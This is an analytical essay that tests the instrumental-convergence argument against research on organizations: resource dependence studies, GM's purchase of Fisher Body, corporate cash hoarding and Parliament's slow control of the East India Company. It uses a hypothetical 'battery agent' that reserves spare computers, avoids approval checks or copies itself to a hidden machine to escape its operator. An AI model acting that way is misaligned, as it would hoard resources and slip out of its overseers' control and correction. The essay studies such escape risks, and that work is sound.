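A simple calculation shows how dissimilarity weakens evidence without removing it. Suppose that you begin by thinking it 50% likely that capable AI would try to reduce its dependence. You also think there is a probability $r$ that AI would behave as organizations do, for some shared reason, and that otherwise organizations are no guide. Now suppose that researchers prove beyond doubt that organizations do try to reduce their dependence, and that this leaves $r$ unchanged. Your new probability for AI should be:

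$r \times 1 + (1 - r) \times 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5r$

If $r$ is 0.5, the probability rises to 75%. If $r$ is 0.1, the probability rises slightly, to 55%. Studying another thousand companies wouldn't raise the probability further, because the remaining doubt is about whether AI resembles companies.

Some differences between organizations and AI strengthen the evidence, although the calculation treats every difference as a reason for doubt. Divided loyalties and fear of prosecution may discourage organizations from trying to escape outside control. If they often try anyway, an agent without those restraints should be more likely to try, provided it has the same reason. This argument fails if the reason is something only the human members have, such as a wish to keep their jobs.

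## Which organizations reduce dependence, and whether it frees them

Organizations that depend heavily on outsiders do only slightly more than other organizations to manage that dependence. *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory* (Drees and Heugens, 2013) is the best summary of the evidence. It is a meta-analysis that combines the numerical results of 157 tests of the theory. The figures below come from the accepted manuscript, which covered 147.

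Drees and Heugens searched eight databases and nine leading journals, and asked researchers for unpublished results. They looked for correlations between dependence and five arrangements, and between those arrangements and outcomes such as autonomy. The arrangements were board interlocks (one person sitting on the boards of two organizations), alliances, joint ventures, mergers, and in-sourcing (building the ability to make something oneself). They included any study that reported a relevant correlation, even if it was mainly about something else.

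### How strongly dependence predicts action

The correlations between dependence and the five arrangements ranged from 0.08 to 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that two things rise together perfectly. Suppose that 100 of 200 firms form an alliance. With a correlation of 0.08, 54 of the 100 more dependent firms would form one, compared with 46 of the 100 less dependent firms. With a correlation of 0.17, the split would be about 58 to 42. Someone who knew only how dependent a firm was could predict what it would do only slightly better than by guessing.

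Drees and Heugens call the effects small by the usual standards but similar to those for other major theories of organizations. They found no sign that published studies reported stronger results than unpublished ones, although only seven of their 147 studies were unpublished. Among the American studies, more recent publications reported a weaker link between dependence and action, even after adjusting for the period studied. This may be because research methods had improved, in which case the true link could be weaker than the average estimate.

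The meta-analysis also leaves out two of the cheapest tactics. A bicycle firm that finds a second gear supplier or stockpiles gears has not entered any of the five arrangements. Turner and colleagues' theorem fits these tactics best, so the small correlations are weak evidence about whether organizations keep their options open when it is cheap to do so.

### Whether the arrangements bring autonomy

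Only some of the arrangements are associated with greater autonomy. The last column below shows each arrangement's link with autonomy after Drees and Heugens adjusted for the other arrangements and for characteristics such as an organization's age, size and debt.

| Arrangement | Correlation with dependence | Correlation with autonomy | Adjusted link with autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board interlocks | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
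| Alliances | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Joint ventures | 0.11 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| In-sourcing | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Mergers | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Organizations with alliances or interlocks had somewhat more autonomy, while those that merged or entered joint ventures had no more autonomy than the rest after adjustment. Drees and Heugens's explanation is that an organization can leave an alliance fairly easily but can't easily recover the money it spent buying another company. This fits Davis and Cobb's ranking, which puts outright purchase last. It also gives some reason to doubt that owning one's supplies is the surest way to become independent, at least for organizations that have to pay for them.

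But the studies' measures of autonomy had little to do with a supplier's demands. They included cash on hand, independence from government, control by managers rather than a founder, and the power of one department within a larger organization. None of these shows whether the bicycle firm could refuse its gear maker's demands. Cash is an especially poor measure for mergers, because a firm that spends its savings on buying its gear maker will look less autonomous even if no outsider can now stop its production.

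If dependence limits autonomy, more dependent organizations should have less of it, but Drees and Heugens found a positive correlation of 0.15 between the two. It seems more likely that the measures don't capture what Pfeffer and Salancik meant by "dependence" and "autonomy" than that dependent organizations defend themselves so well that they end up freer than the rest.

The correlations also don't show what causes what. An alliance might make a firm more autonomous, but a firm with plenty of cash may also attract allies more easily. The same problem affects Drees and Heugens's finding that more autonomous organizations performed slightly better, as measured by profits or market value. They take it as evidence that many organizations value autonomy for what it brings, which would support the comparison with AI. But profitable firms also tend to accumulate cash, and some of the studies counted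 cash as autonomy.

### When the law closes one route

In 1992 the US government issued stricter guidelines on mergers between competitors. Drees and Heugens split the American studies at that year to see whether organizations changed how they dealt with dependence. From 1992 on, but not before, dependence was more strongly linked to interlocks, alliances and joint ventures than to in-sourcing, their baseline. The link between dependence and mergers did not weaken, though the mergers became less profitable. The abstract therefore overstates the result when it describes organizations as having "fled" from mergers to these less regulated arrangements.

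If the law caused this, it suggests that an agent prevented from escaping control in one way may rely more on other ways. But the change after 1992 may not have happened because of the guidelines. Davis and Cobb note that alliances have become far more common since 1978, and firms had many reasons to form them. The guidelines were also mainly about competitors, whereas the theory is largely about suppliers and customers. Earlier antitrust laws, passed in 1950 and 1976, had no detectable effect on any of the arrangements that Drees and Heugens could study.

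### Why the most dependent may be stuck

A firm may have a strong reason to escape dependence and be unable to do so. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) found evidence of this in mergers between US public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. Earlier researchers had combined mutual dependence and power imbalance into a single concept, interdependence. When Casciaro and Piskorski separated the two, they found that mutual dependence encouraged mergers while power imbalance hindered them.

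In the earlier example, the bicycle firm's dependence on its gear maker was 8 and the gear maker's on the firm was 3, which gives a mutual dependence of 11 and an imbalance of 5. In another pair, the figures are 6 and 5, so mutual dependence is again 11 but the imbalance is only 1. Casciaro and Piskorski's result implies that the second pair is more likely to merge. A merger needs the consent of both sides, and in the second pair both have a lot to lose if their dealings break down. The gear maker benefits from its advantage and has little reason to give it up for a low price. The bicycle firm is therefore less likely to get a merger than either company in the second pair, even though it has more reason to want one.

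This may partly explain why the correlations in the meta-analysis are so small. Suppose 20% of slightly dependent firms want to escape and 90% of those can, so 18% do. Among very dependent firms, suppose 80% want to escape but only a quarter of those can, so 20% do. The two groups escape at almost the same rate, although firms in the second group are four times as likely to want to. A researcher who counted only successful escapes would conclude that dependence hardly matters.

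Likewise, even if the battery agent never left its operator's computers, it might have wanted to. But someone who believes in a universal wish for autonomy could use this reasoning to explain away any failure to find it. We need separate evidence of the wish, such as failed attempts to buy a supplier or offers that the stronger side turned down.

Drees and Heugens did not find the same contrast. Power imbalance and mutual dependence were both weakly correlated with the formation of arrangements, at an average of 0.10 each. However, they combined all five arrangements in that comparison. An imbalance could make a merger harder but an alliance or a board seat more attractive, since the weaker side can offer these without buying the stronger one. That would reconcile the two results, but neither study shows that this happened.

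*When More Power Makes You Worse Off* (Piskorski and Casciaro, 2006) argues that when two parties need each other a great deal, the one that gains relative power can end up with less. It gets a larger share of what they produce together, but the weaker party feels unfairly treated and they do less business. For example, equal partners dividing gains of 100 get 50 each, but if one becomes strong enough to take 70% and the total falls to 60, it gets only 42. Profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 supported the prediction. People arguing about AI seldom consider this effect. However, it depends on the weaker party being free to do less business, so it would offer little protection against an agent that could compel people to cooperate.

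### What industry data can't show

Many early tests of the theory compared industries and then drew conclusions about firms. But industry totals can't show whether the firms that buy suppliers are the ones that depend on them most. For example, if the bicycle industry buys a lot of gears and bicycle companies often buy gear companies, the buyers might be the largest bicycle companies, which have the most money and depend least on any one gear maker.

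Davis and Cobb illustrate the mistake with the 2008 US presidential election. Well over 90% of Black voters supported Barack Obama, yet the correlation between a state's share of Black residents and its share of votes for Obama was slightly negative. Someone who saw only the state totals might have concluded that Black voters leaned against him.

Pfeffer and Salancik reported that competitors were more likely to share directors when a few firms dominated their industry, but they were probably counting firms as competitors because of very broad industry categories. "Chemicals", for example, included the drug company Merck, the cosmetics company Avon and the paint maker Sherwin-Williams. American law has forbidden competitors to share directors since 1914, and Davis and Cobb say that there are no true cases at the level of firms.

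Later researchers have used more data on individual firms, and the meta-analysis includes many such studies. But Casciaro and Piskorski's evidence is also about dependence between industries, so it too could miss differences between firms in the same industry. The comparison with AI needs evidence that the same agent that depends on another tries to escape that dependence.

### Charities and their funders

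Most of these studies are about companies, nearly all of which aim to make money. A better test of instrumental convergence is whether organizations with other purposes behave the same way. Charities are useful here because the people who pay for their work are usually not the people it is meant to help.

Mitchell (2014), in *Strategic Responses to Resource Dependence Among Transnational NGOs*, drew on interviews with the leaders of 152 international charities registered in the United States. These included human rights, environmental and relief organizations, with budgets ranging from under $1 million to over $10 million. Mitchell identified eleven responses to dependence on donors. Some, such as diversification, commercialization and selectivity, could make a charity less dependent on any one donor. Others, such as alignment and compromise, sound more like giving donors some of what they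 want. Mitchell concluded that some of the eleven responses help charities resist outside control and even influence donors' preferences.

This is fairly good evidence that the tactics are not limited to businesses. It is weaker evidence of how often charities choose independence over compliance, because the leaders were describing their own organizations and few would want to seem to take orders from donors.

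Figures on where charities get their money show less independence than these accounts suggest. In *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding*, Kelley, Senbet and colleagues (2025) studied 175 civil rights, environmental and youth organizations and sorted their income into five categories: government, foundations, individual donors, companies and earned revenue. For 74% of the organizations, a single category supplied at least half of income. Only 11% clearly relied on a mix, and the rest published too little information to tell.

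These charities may still be less dependent than they look, because Emerson's definition concerns dependence on a particular party, which the categories don't measure. A charity with 10,000 small donors gets all its money from one category, but no donor can dictate to it. Kelley and colleagues found that organizations often look for several funders within their main category. For example, one that relies on government money might combine local, state and federal grants.

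It is also unclear whether diversification makes charities more secure. Hung and Hager reviewed decades of research on this question in *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health* (2019). In a summary for Nonprofit Quarterly, they reported that varied income sometimes improves a charity's finances, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes does harm. The results conflict partly because researchers measure financial health in many ways, from growth to survival, and partly because new income can be expensive to raise and can displace existing income. In one of their examples, a museum visitor buys a book that earns the museum $15, feels that this is support enough and decides against donating $150.

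Newer studies haven't settled whether diversifying income helps. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* (2025) found that diversification harmed the finances of emergency nonprofits, in a sample of 11,335 covering 2003 to 2020. In a dissertation on the effects of the 2008 recession, Choi found that diversification made income steadier in normal times but helped less in the downturn. Having several sources of income gives less protection when one event can affect them all, and a recession can reduce donations, government grants and sales at once.

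These studies measure charities' finances rather than their autonomy, and a charity might reasonably accept worse finances in exchange for more say over its work. Hung and Hager count autonomy as a separate benefit of varied income, but they leave open whether depending on many funders is better than depending on one.

### Turning down money to stay independent

Some organizations give up resources to protect their autonomy. *We don't want your money* (Cochrane and Wilson, 2024) collected cases of charities that refused donations and found that independence was the most common reason. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch refuse government funding so that they can criticize governments openly. The medical charity MSF turned down US government money in 2004, when the conditions included government control over its communications and hiring.

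Nobody had kept a record of such refusals, so the collection can't show how common they are. Charities also have a reason to publicize principled refusals and keep quiet about the money they accept. But the cases show that organizations sometimes value autonomy more than income. Cochrane and Wilson treat independence as the foundation of the other humanitarian principles, because a charity under a donor's control may be unable to help people impartially or stay neutral in a war. On their view, independence helps a charity reach a further goal, as instrumental convergence would lead us to expect.

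Public agencies sometimes make the same choice. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies often care more about autonomy than about larger budgets. A new task may bring money and staff, but it can also bring rivals, hostile constituents and closer supervision. Under J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI long resisted taking on drug enforcement, which could have exposed its agents to bribery and damaged the reputation that protected it from interference. Wilson relied on individual cases, which show that the motive exists but not how often it prevails.

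A simple calculation shows why two charities might respond differently to the same offer. Suppose each has \$10 million a year and a government offers it another \$5 million with conditions attached. If the conditions reduce what every dollar achieves by a fraction $c$, the charity should accept only if:

$15(1 - c) > 10$, so $c < \frac{1}{3}$

A famine relief charity that has to print the donor's name on its sacks of grain might lose 2% of its effectiveness, so it should take the money. A human rights group that takes money from a government might lose half, because nobody would trust its reports about that government. With the money, it would achieve only as much as it could with \$7.5 million and no conditions, so it should refuse. Both organizations are pursuing their goals sensibly, but one acquires resources and the other protects its autonomy.

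Arguments about AI usually treat acquiring resources and resisting control as parts of a single tendency to seek power. The two can conflict when the resources belong to someone who can set conditions. If the battery agent's operator offered it twice as much computing power in exchange for much closer monitoring, the agent could gain the resources only by accepting more control. We couldn't predict its choice without knowing how much the monitoring would interfere with what it wanted. An agent that could take the computers would face no such conflict, because it would get them without the operator's conditions.

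## Why organizations do it: security, cost or managers' interests

A human rights group that turns down government money can explain that people would not trust its reports if it took the money. It is harder to know why a company buys its supplier. If the bicycle firm buys its gear maker, it may want to protect its production from a supplier that could refuse to deliver, or to save the expense of negotiating contracts. Its managers may also want a larger company to run, or they may be copying a rival that has just bought its own gear maker.

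The motive matters because only the wish for security closely matches the argument that capable AI would seek power. Organizations with almost any purpose would have reason to want security. A firm that only wanted to save on contracts would be content to stay dependent if good contracts became cheap. Managers who want a bigger company are serving themselves, and a firm that copies its rivals may gain nothing. Since all four motives can lead to the same purchase, we can't tell them apart by counting purchases. Economists have argued for decades about the motive for one such purchase.

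### General Motors and Fisher Body

About nine in ten American cars had open bodies in 1919. General Motors (GM) expected closed bodies to become important but didn't know how to make them. Fisher Body, a Detroit company run by six brothers, knew how. That year GM bought 60% of Fisher and agreed to buy nearly all its closed bodies from it for ten years, at Fisher's production cost plus 17.6%. The brothers stayed in charge for the first five years, because GM could vote its shares only if all four trustees agreed, and Fisher's side had named two of them. In 1926 GM bought the other 40%.

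The best-known explanation comes from Klein, Crawford and Alchian's *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). They saw the purchase as GM's answer to a "holdup", in which one company exploits a partner that has committed itself and can't easily go elsewhere. Fisher needed special machinery to make GM's car bodies, so GM promised to buy only from Fisher. This protected Fisher but left GM open to a holdup. When demand for closed cars rose sharply, according to Klein and colleagues, Fisher refused to put its body plants next to GM's assembly plants. Klein later added that Fisher used too much labor, because it collected a 17.6% markup on every dollar it spent.

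Suppose a body costs Fisher $100 to make, so GM pays $117.60. If Fisher uses a wasteful method that costs $120, GM pays $141.12. GM pays $23.52 more for each body, but Fisher's margin grows by only $3.52. The other $20 is waste, so both companies could gain from a merger that ended it. On this account, GM paid to end its dependence on Fisher because the dependence was costing it money.

In 2000 several papers disputed this story. Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, showed that Fisher had built one plant after another near GM's, in places such as Flint, Lansing and St. Louis. He also found no evidence of wasteful methods. By 1924 three of the Fisher brothers sat on GM's board, and Coase thought it ludicrous that GM would have kept promoting people who were cheating it.

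Freeland (2000) argued in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* that GM mainly wanted the Fisher brothers themselves. It had tried to hire four of them before it bought any shares, and it nearly lost them when their contracts ran out in 1924. To keep them, it gave them a stake in its own stock plan, so they would lose money if GM did badly. The voting trust expired at the same time, so GM could have used its 60% stake to overrule them. By 1926 GM had further reasons to buy the rest of Fisher. It wanted to design bodies and chassis together, stop rivals from using Fisher's factories, and keep the remaining shares away from unfriendly buyers.

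Other critics also emphasized cooperation. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, found trust rather than opportunism between the companies before the merger. *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006), a blog post about the controversy, reports that they thought the merger improved coordination of production and inventories. It also reports that Helper, MacDuffie and Sabel suggested the merger helped the two companies learn from each other. Freeland doubts this, because eight years later GM's managers still knew little about making bodies.

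Klein replied with a different version of the holdup. In *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm* (Klein, 2000), he agreed that the contract had worked well until 1924, and he counted 12 of the 14 plants that Fisher added in those years as near GM's. But GM's output rose 42% in 1925 and another 48% in 1926, and closed bodies went from 43% to 72% of the industry's sales in two years. GM wanted Fisher to make Buick bodies in Flint, next to the Buick factory. Fisher insisted on making them in Detroit, 57 miles away, and charging its 17.6% markup on the extra labor and transport costs. GM's president, Alfred Sloan, later testified that buying the rest of Fisher had been "a must".

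Fisher had ordinary reasons to refuse. It supplied Chrysler from Detroit, and a huge plant in Flint would have been useful mainly to GM, whose contract had only four years left. Even Klein thought it reasonable for Fisher to want a longer commitment first, but he complained that Fisher used the existing contract to make GM pay for the delay.

In *The Holdup Game*, Brooks (2016) separates the points researchers now agree on from those they still dispute. Brooks helped Coase with his research, so he is not neutral, but he quotes Klein's concessions directly.

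| Question | Klein's position | His critics' position | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Fisher put its plants far from GM's before 1925? | Yes, in his papers up to 1998 | No | Settled: Klein now agrees that it did not |
| Did Fisher use wasteful methods? | Yes, in his papers up to 1998 | No evidence of it | Klein seems to have dropped the claim |
| Was the refusal to move to Flint a holdup? | Yes | No, an ordinary business dispute | Open |
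| Did the 17.6% markup still apply after 1924? | Yes | Perhaps not | Open: some of the documents are no longer available |

In *The Economic Lessons of Fisher Body – General Motors* (Klein, 2007), Klein proposed yet another date for the holdup, 1922, when GM wanted new body plants beside its Chevrolet factories and ended up financing three of the six. Brooks objects that the contract didn't say who should pay for such plants, so splitting the cost was a reasonable outcome. He also wonders whether any fact could persuade Klein that there was no holdup.

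### Fear without exploitation

Resource dependence theory doesn't require a holdup to have happened, since power in Emerson's sense exists even if nobody uses it. Coase accepted historians' account of why GM bought its first stake in 1919. In that account, GM's leaders wanted assured control over their largest and most critical supplier, and they could not risk the Fisher brothers refusing to renew the contract on acceptable terms.

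The brothers similarly feared that GM and Ford would start making their own bodies and leave them with only the smaller carmakers as customers. In 1913 or 1914 they set up an engine company so that they could make whole cars if they had to, and they hid the plan by producing a truck engine. GM and the brothers each acted before the other had harmed them, as we would expect if security was the motive.

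But the brothers also wanted independence for its own sake. They hated to see the family business disappear, and according to Coase, their strong-willed mother firmly supported them. Their behavior is therefore weaker evidence that independence is useful to agents with other goals.

GM still depended on the Fisher brothers' knowledge after it bought Fisher Body. The brothers kept its management separate from the rest of GM, so nobody else learned the business. In 1934, after losing a fortune in the Depression, they threatened to leave together unless they got an option to buy GM shares. GM's leaders described the demand as "almost a 'hold up'" and gave in. Freeland concludes that the only clear evidence of a holdup comes from after the merger.

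GM's purchase also affected its rivals. Ford, Chrysler, Hudson and others soon stopped buying from Fisher because they expected GM to take all its output. Hudson's profits fell from $21.4 million to $5.4 million in a year, largely because it had to buy its own body plants and bring out new models. If Freeland is right that GM intended this, GM wanted to weaken its rivals as well as depend less on a supplier. An AI system with both motives would be more dangerous than one that only wanted a reliable supply.

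### Saving costs or gaining control

The holdup explanation belongs to transaction cost economics, a theory that explains why firms make some things themselves and buy others. Transaction costs are the costs of finding a partner, negotiating a contract, checking that the partner keeps to it and revising it when conditions change. Owning a supplier lets managers settle disputes by giving orders, but it weakens incentives, because a division can't lose its customer as easily as an outside supplier can. According to the theory, managers choose whichever arrangement costs less overall.

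Suppose disputes with the gear maker cost the bicycle firm $100,000 a year, and making its own gears would add $60,000 a year to production costs. Transaction cost economics predicts that the firm will buy or build a gear factory. If a better contract cut the cost of disputes to $40,000, the theory predicts that the firm will keep buying gears. Under resource dependence theory, the firm could choose a factory in both cases, since the gear maker could still refuse to renew the contract. The acquisitions that best distinguish the two theories are therefore those that raise a firm's costs but give it more control. Davis and Cobb note that Pfeffer and Salancik expected such acquisitions, which might do little for consumers or shareholders.

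GM paid $136 million in its own stock for Fisher shares that the market valued at $92.3 million, a premium of about 47%. Klein thinks GM was paying the Fisher brothers to move production to Flint. But a company that feared losing its most important supplier might have paid the same premium to secure its supply, so the purchase isn't decisive evidence for either motive.

Coase himself doubted that such risks usually lead to mergers. A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company, made car frames with highly automated equipment, much of which was useful only for GM's cars. GM was its main customer, and the two companies worked well together for decades without merging. Businessmen Coase interviewed in the 1930s told him that contracts could deal with the problem. For example, a customer could buy the special equipment and leave it in the supplier's plant. A supplier that cheated would also risk losing future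 business.

Larger studies support transaction cost economics about as weakly as they support resource dependence theory. *Organizing Around Transaction Costs* (Crook, Combs and colleagues, 2013) combined the results of 143 studies and found a correlation of 0.12 between asset specificity (how much value an investment would lose if it were put to another use) and the degree of integration, which runs from simple purchases through alliances to full ownership. The correlation with integration was higher, at 0.24, when managers found it hard to see or judge a partner's work. Drees and Heugens found correlations of 0.08 between dependence and both mergers and in-sourcing.

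These figures don't show which theory is right, because the two often rely on the same facts. If the bicycle firm has designed its frames around one company's gears, switching would be expensive. An economist would call this asset specificity, and a resource dependence theorist would call it a lack of alternatives. The correlation of 0.12 is therefore weak evidence for both theories.

Crook and colleagues did find one pattern that fits the idea of keeping options open. When firms couldn't predict how much they would need or sell, they tended to form alliances and similar partnerships (a correlation of 0.22) and showed no tendency toward full ownership (−0.05). This roughly matches the earlier calculation about exclusive contracts for firms that don't yet know what they will need, although the alliance figure comes from only three studies.

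### Factories that don't supply their owners

If firms buy suppliers to secure their inputs, those suppliers should ship inputs to them. Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson tested this in *Vertical Integration and Input Flows* (2014), using records of shipments from American plants. They studied firms that owned plants at successive stages of production, such as a plant that makes gears and one that assembles bicycles. About half of the upstream plants, which made the inputs, reported no shipments to their own firm's downstream plants.

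This finding is a serious problem for the view that every case of vertical integration is an attempt to secure supplies. If the bicycle firm owns a gear factory but sells all the factory's gears to other companies, it still depends on an outside gear maker. The finding may also help explain why Drees and Heugens found that merged organizations had no more autonomy than others after adjustment, since many of the mergers may have had nothing to do with dependence.

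Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson suggest that firms own such chains to share intangible inputs, such as good management and knowledge of the business. When a plant changed owners, it started to resemble its new owner's other plants. Their explanation is close to Freeland's account of why GM wanted the Fisher brothers. Resource dependence theory could also explain these cases if knowledge counts as a resource that outsiders might withhold, but the theory would then be much harder to test, because almost any purchase gives the buyer some knowledge.

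The bicycle firm might instead own the factory as insurance, selling the gears to others in normal years and keeping them if its supplier failed. Records of ordinary shipments can't rule this out, so researchers would need to look at what happens after a supplier fails. If firms that don't normally supply their own plants started doing so, the security explanation would regain some support.

### Why companies hold so much cash

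Cash is a simpler test than ownership, because a company that saves money doesn't also have to manage another business. If security is the motive, companies hold cash in case outsiders refuse to lend when they need money.

Suppose the bicycle firm will need $1 million next year for a project that would bring it a profit of $500,000. If there is a 10% chance that no bank will lend to it, going without savings costs it $50,000 on average. If holding $1 million in cash costs it 3% a year in lost returns, or $30,000, it should hold the cash. If the chance of a refusal falls to 5%, the average cost of going without savings falls to $25,000, and it should rely on the bank. A firm with this motive decides how much cash to hold based on how reliable its lenders are and how steady its own income is.

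In *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?*, Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2009) found that the average American industrial firm's cash rose from 10.5% of its assets in 1980 to 23.2% in 2006. This was mostly because firms' income had become riskier, they did more research and they kept smaller inventories. By the end of the period, the average firm had enough cash to pay off all its debts.

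Jensen (1986) argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* that managers can benefit personally from keeping spare cash in the company. If they pay it out to shareholders, they control less money and have to return to investors, who may question their plans, to fund the next project. Keeping the cash lets managers avoid this scrutiny and expand the company beyond the size that serves its owners best, which tends to raise the managers' own pay and power. Jensen's main example was the oil industry, which had far more cash than good ways to invest it. Mobil, for instance, bought the owner of a department store chain.

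If security is the main motive, the companies holding the most cash should be young, risky ones that banks are reluctant to lend to, whereas if Jensen is right, they should be established ones with steady profits and few good projects. Bates, Kahle and Stulz found that the growth in cash holdings was concentrated among firms that paid no dividends, and found no consistent evidence that managers' self-interest had contributed to it. But they were explaining only the increase, so self-interest could still account for some of the cash that companies had held all along.

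Investors' valuations suggest that cash reserves serve managers' interests at shareholders' expense in some companies. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith (2007), in *Corporate Governance and the Value of Cash Holdings*, estimated that investors valued a dollar of cash at 42 to 88 cents in poorly governed companies and about twice as much in well-governed ones. Investors presumably expected managers who faced little scrutiny to waste some of the money. The average value of a dollar of cash across companies rose from 61 cents in the 1980s to $1.04 in the 1990s and $1.12 in the 2000s, according to *Why Has the Value of Cash Increased Over Time?* (Bates, Chang and Chi, 2018).

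Companies also hold cash for tax reasons. *Understanding the Rise in Corporate Cash* (Faulkender, Hankins and Petersen, 2019) traced much of the cash that American multinationals held abroad to low foreign tax rates. Until the law changed in 2017, these companies often owed additional tax if they brought the money home. A company with a large foreign cash balance may therefore have been avoiding that tax rather than protecting itself from its lenders.

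Organizations also imitate one another. According to Davis and Cobb, layoffs, spinoffs and outsourcing had replaced growth and diversification as the main strategies of American companies by the 1990s. It seems unlikely that thousands of companies had found new and better ways to manage their dependence at about the same time. Some were probably copying others, though changes in antitrust policy and pressure from shareholders could have produced a similar pattern. If companies often copy one another, the fact that many diversify is weaker evidence that diversification is useful than if each had decided independently.

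### The same motives in an AI system

If the battery agent reserves twice as many computers as its work requires, its motive could resemble any of these, and the operator would need to respond differently to each.

If the agent wants security, it reserves the extra computers because it might lose the ones it has. Such behavior would be the best evidence for instrumental convergence, since an agent looking for new medicines or better train timetables would have the same reason. The agent should reserve less when its supply becomes more reliable, just as the bicycle firm needs less cash when its bank is more likely to lend. But an operator can reassure the agent only to a limited extent. A gear maker loses very little by promising to deliver whatever happens, while an operator that promised never to withdraw the computers would be giving up its control over the agent.

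An agent that wants to save time might reserve computers because each request takes an hour to approve. It would not object to the operator's control itself, and faster approvals would solve the problem. Saving time is useful for almost any goal, so many agents might behave this way, but that wouldn't show that they would resist being switched off. The behavior could still be harmful if approval takes an hour because somebody is checking the request carefully, since the agent would also avoid that check.

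Applied to AI, Jensen's explanation treats the agent as the manager and the operator as the shareholders. An agent whose aims differed from its operator's might keep spare computers to do work the operator would not approve. It would have reason to keep them even if its supply was secure and approvals were instant. Jensen's remedy was to make managers pay out the cash they didn't need, and an operator could similarly take back unused computers after every task.

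Self-interested managers have some relevance to instrumental convergence because they are goal-directed agents too. Control over money helps them get whatever they want, which is the convergence thesis applied to a person instead of a company. However, Jensen's managers also gain pay and status from running a bigger company. An AI system would have that kind of reason to seek growth only if its training had made it want something similar to pay or status.

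Finally, the agent might be imitating the human writing it was trained on, which includes business histories and stories about machines that escape their makers. A language model could reserve extra computers because capable agents do so in these texts, even if the computers didn't help with its task. Changing the training data might then remove the habit. Until then, models from different companies might all behave alike because they were trained on similar texts, and an observer could easily mistake this for instrumental convergence.

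## How far organizations escape control, and what stops them

An agent that reserves spare computers, whatever its motive, still runs on machines that its operator can switch off. Similarly, most organizations that reduce their dependence on one outsider are still subject to others. A gear maker can refuse to sell to the bicycle firm, but shareholders can dismiss the firm's managers or sell the whole company to somebody the managers dislike. A government can fine the firm, forbid a merger or close it down.

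The AI argument is mainly about escape from people with authority over the agent. Owners and governments have such authority over a firm, but suppliers don't. A firm that finds a second supplier is therefore weaker evidence for the argument than a firm that escaped its shareholders or its government would be.

The battery agent's operator has all of these roles, since it supplies the agent's computers, owns the agent and decides what the agent may do. If the agent copied itself to a computer the operator didn't know about, it would escape the operator in every role at once, which no firm can do by changing suppliers. The operator would still legally own the agent, and the police could still seize the computer if they found it.

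### The East India Company

The English East India Company may have come closer than any other company to escaping its government's control. World History Encyclopedia's *Fall of the East India Company* calls it the largest and most successful private enterprise ever created. It began in 1600 as a group of merchants whose royal charter gave them the sole right to English trade with Asia. In India they needed local rulers' permission to trade. By 1765, after several military victories, the Company had won the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighboring regions, which together had more people than Britain.

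Each gain left the Company less constrained by others. Its monopoly kept other English merchants from competing with it. As the effective ruler of Bengal, it no longer had to ask anyone there for permission to trade. It could buy Indian goods with taxes it had collected in India, so it needed less silver from Britain. Its private army could protect these gains and conquer more territory. This went further than vertical integration, such as the bicycle firm buying its gear maker, because the Company had taken over a government.

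According to Banglapedia's *Board of Control*, the East India Company set up its state in Bengal without Parliament's formal assent, and Parliament paid no attention to how it governed until 1773. Before then, Parliament mostly wanted a share of the money. FIBIS's *East India Company Acts of Parliament*, a list compiled for family historians, includes a 1767 act that recognized the Company's right to Bengal's taxes in return for annual payments to the British treasury.

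The Company began to lose its independence when it ran short of money. A terrible famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, the Company's officials were extremely corrupt, and the region's economy collapsed. Although the Company had just acquired the tax revenue of a large country, it came close to bankruptcy. Parliament lent it money in 1773. In exchange, the Company had to recognize the British state's ultimate authority over its Indian territories, as the UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* explains. Parliament also created a governor-general to run those territories with a council of four.

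After that, Parliament took control in stages:

- **1784:** A new Board of Control, with six members appointed by the government, began to supervise the Company's political affairs. Qatar Digital Library notes that the directors kept control of trade and of appointments to jobs.
- **1793:** The *East India Company Act 1793* extended the Company's monopoly for twenty years, after which Parliament could end it on three years' notice.
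- **1813:** Parliament opened most trade with India to other merchants and asserted the Crown's sovereignty over all the Company's territories.
- **1833:** The Company lost its last monopoly, on the China tea trade, and had to stop trading altogether. The Board of Control gained full authority over it.
- **1858:** After a rebellion in India, the Crown took over the Company's territories. Parliament dissolved what was left of the Company in 1874.

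The twenty-year charters were an effective way to do this. Each renewal from 1793 to 1853 took away more of the Company's commercial rights, according to the UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*. The Company had to keep coming back for renewal, so Parliament didn't have to win a single decisive confrontation. The renewals also gave the Company's critics a hearing. IANS's *A Company in crisis* reports that before the 1813 renewal, members of Parliament questioned whether the Company was solvent and whether its dividends were legal. In 1833 James Silk Buckingham, whom the Company had expelled from India for attacking it in his newspaper, told the House of Commons that it was "an absurdity" to put India under a "Joint-Stock Association". The Victorian Web describes the debate as hot-tempered. The Company nevertheless governed India for another 25 years.

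The East India Company had its own army but didn't simply defy Parliament, most likely because the army was in India, while the directors, the shareholders and much of the Company's market were in Britain. It had escaped control in Bengal, but people in London could still restrain it. An AI agent might have no equivalent of a London office, which would make it harder to restrain than the Company was.

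Parliament's motives were mixed. The free trade lobby wanted the Company's business for other merchants and pressed for years to end its monopolies. So the Company lost its privileges partly because rivals stood to profit. It is hard to say how long Parliament would have left it alone if Bengal had stayed profitable and the Company had not needed a loan.

The case supports Grace's claim that people can keep corporations more or less under control, but only if "people" means Parliament. The people of Bengal had no such control, and they remained under foreign rule when the Crown replaced the Company. Even Parliament took 85 years after its first major intervention to gain full control. Similarly, even if humans could regain control of an AI system that had escaped, it would matter how much harm it could do before they succeeded.

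### Owners who sold the company

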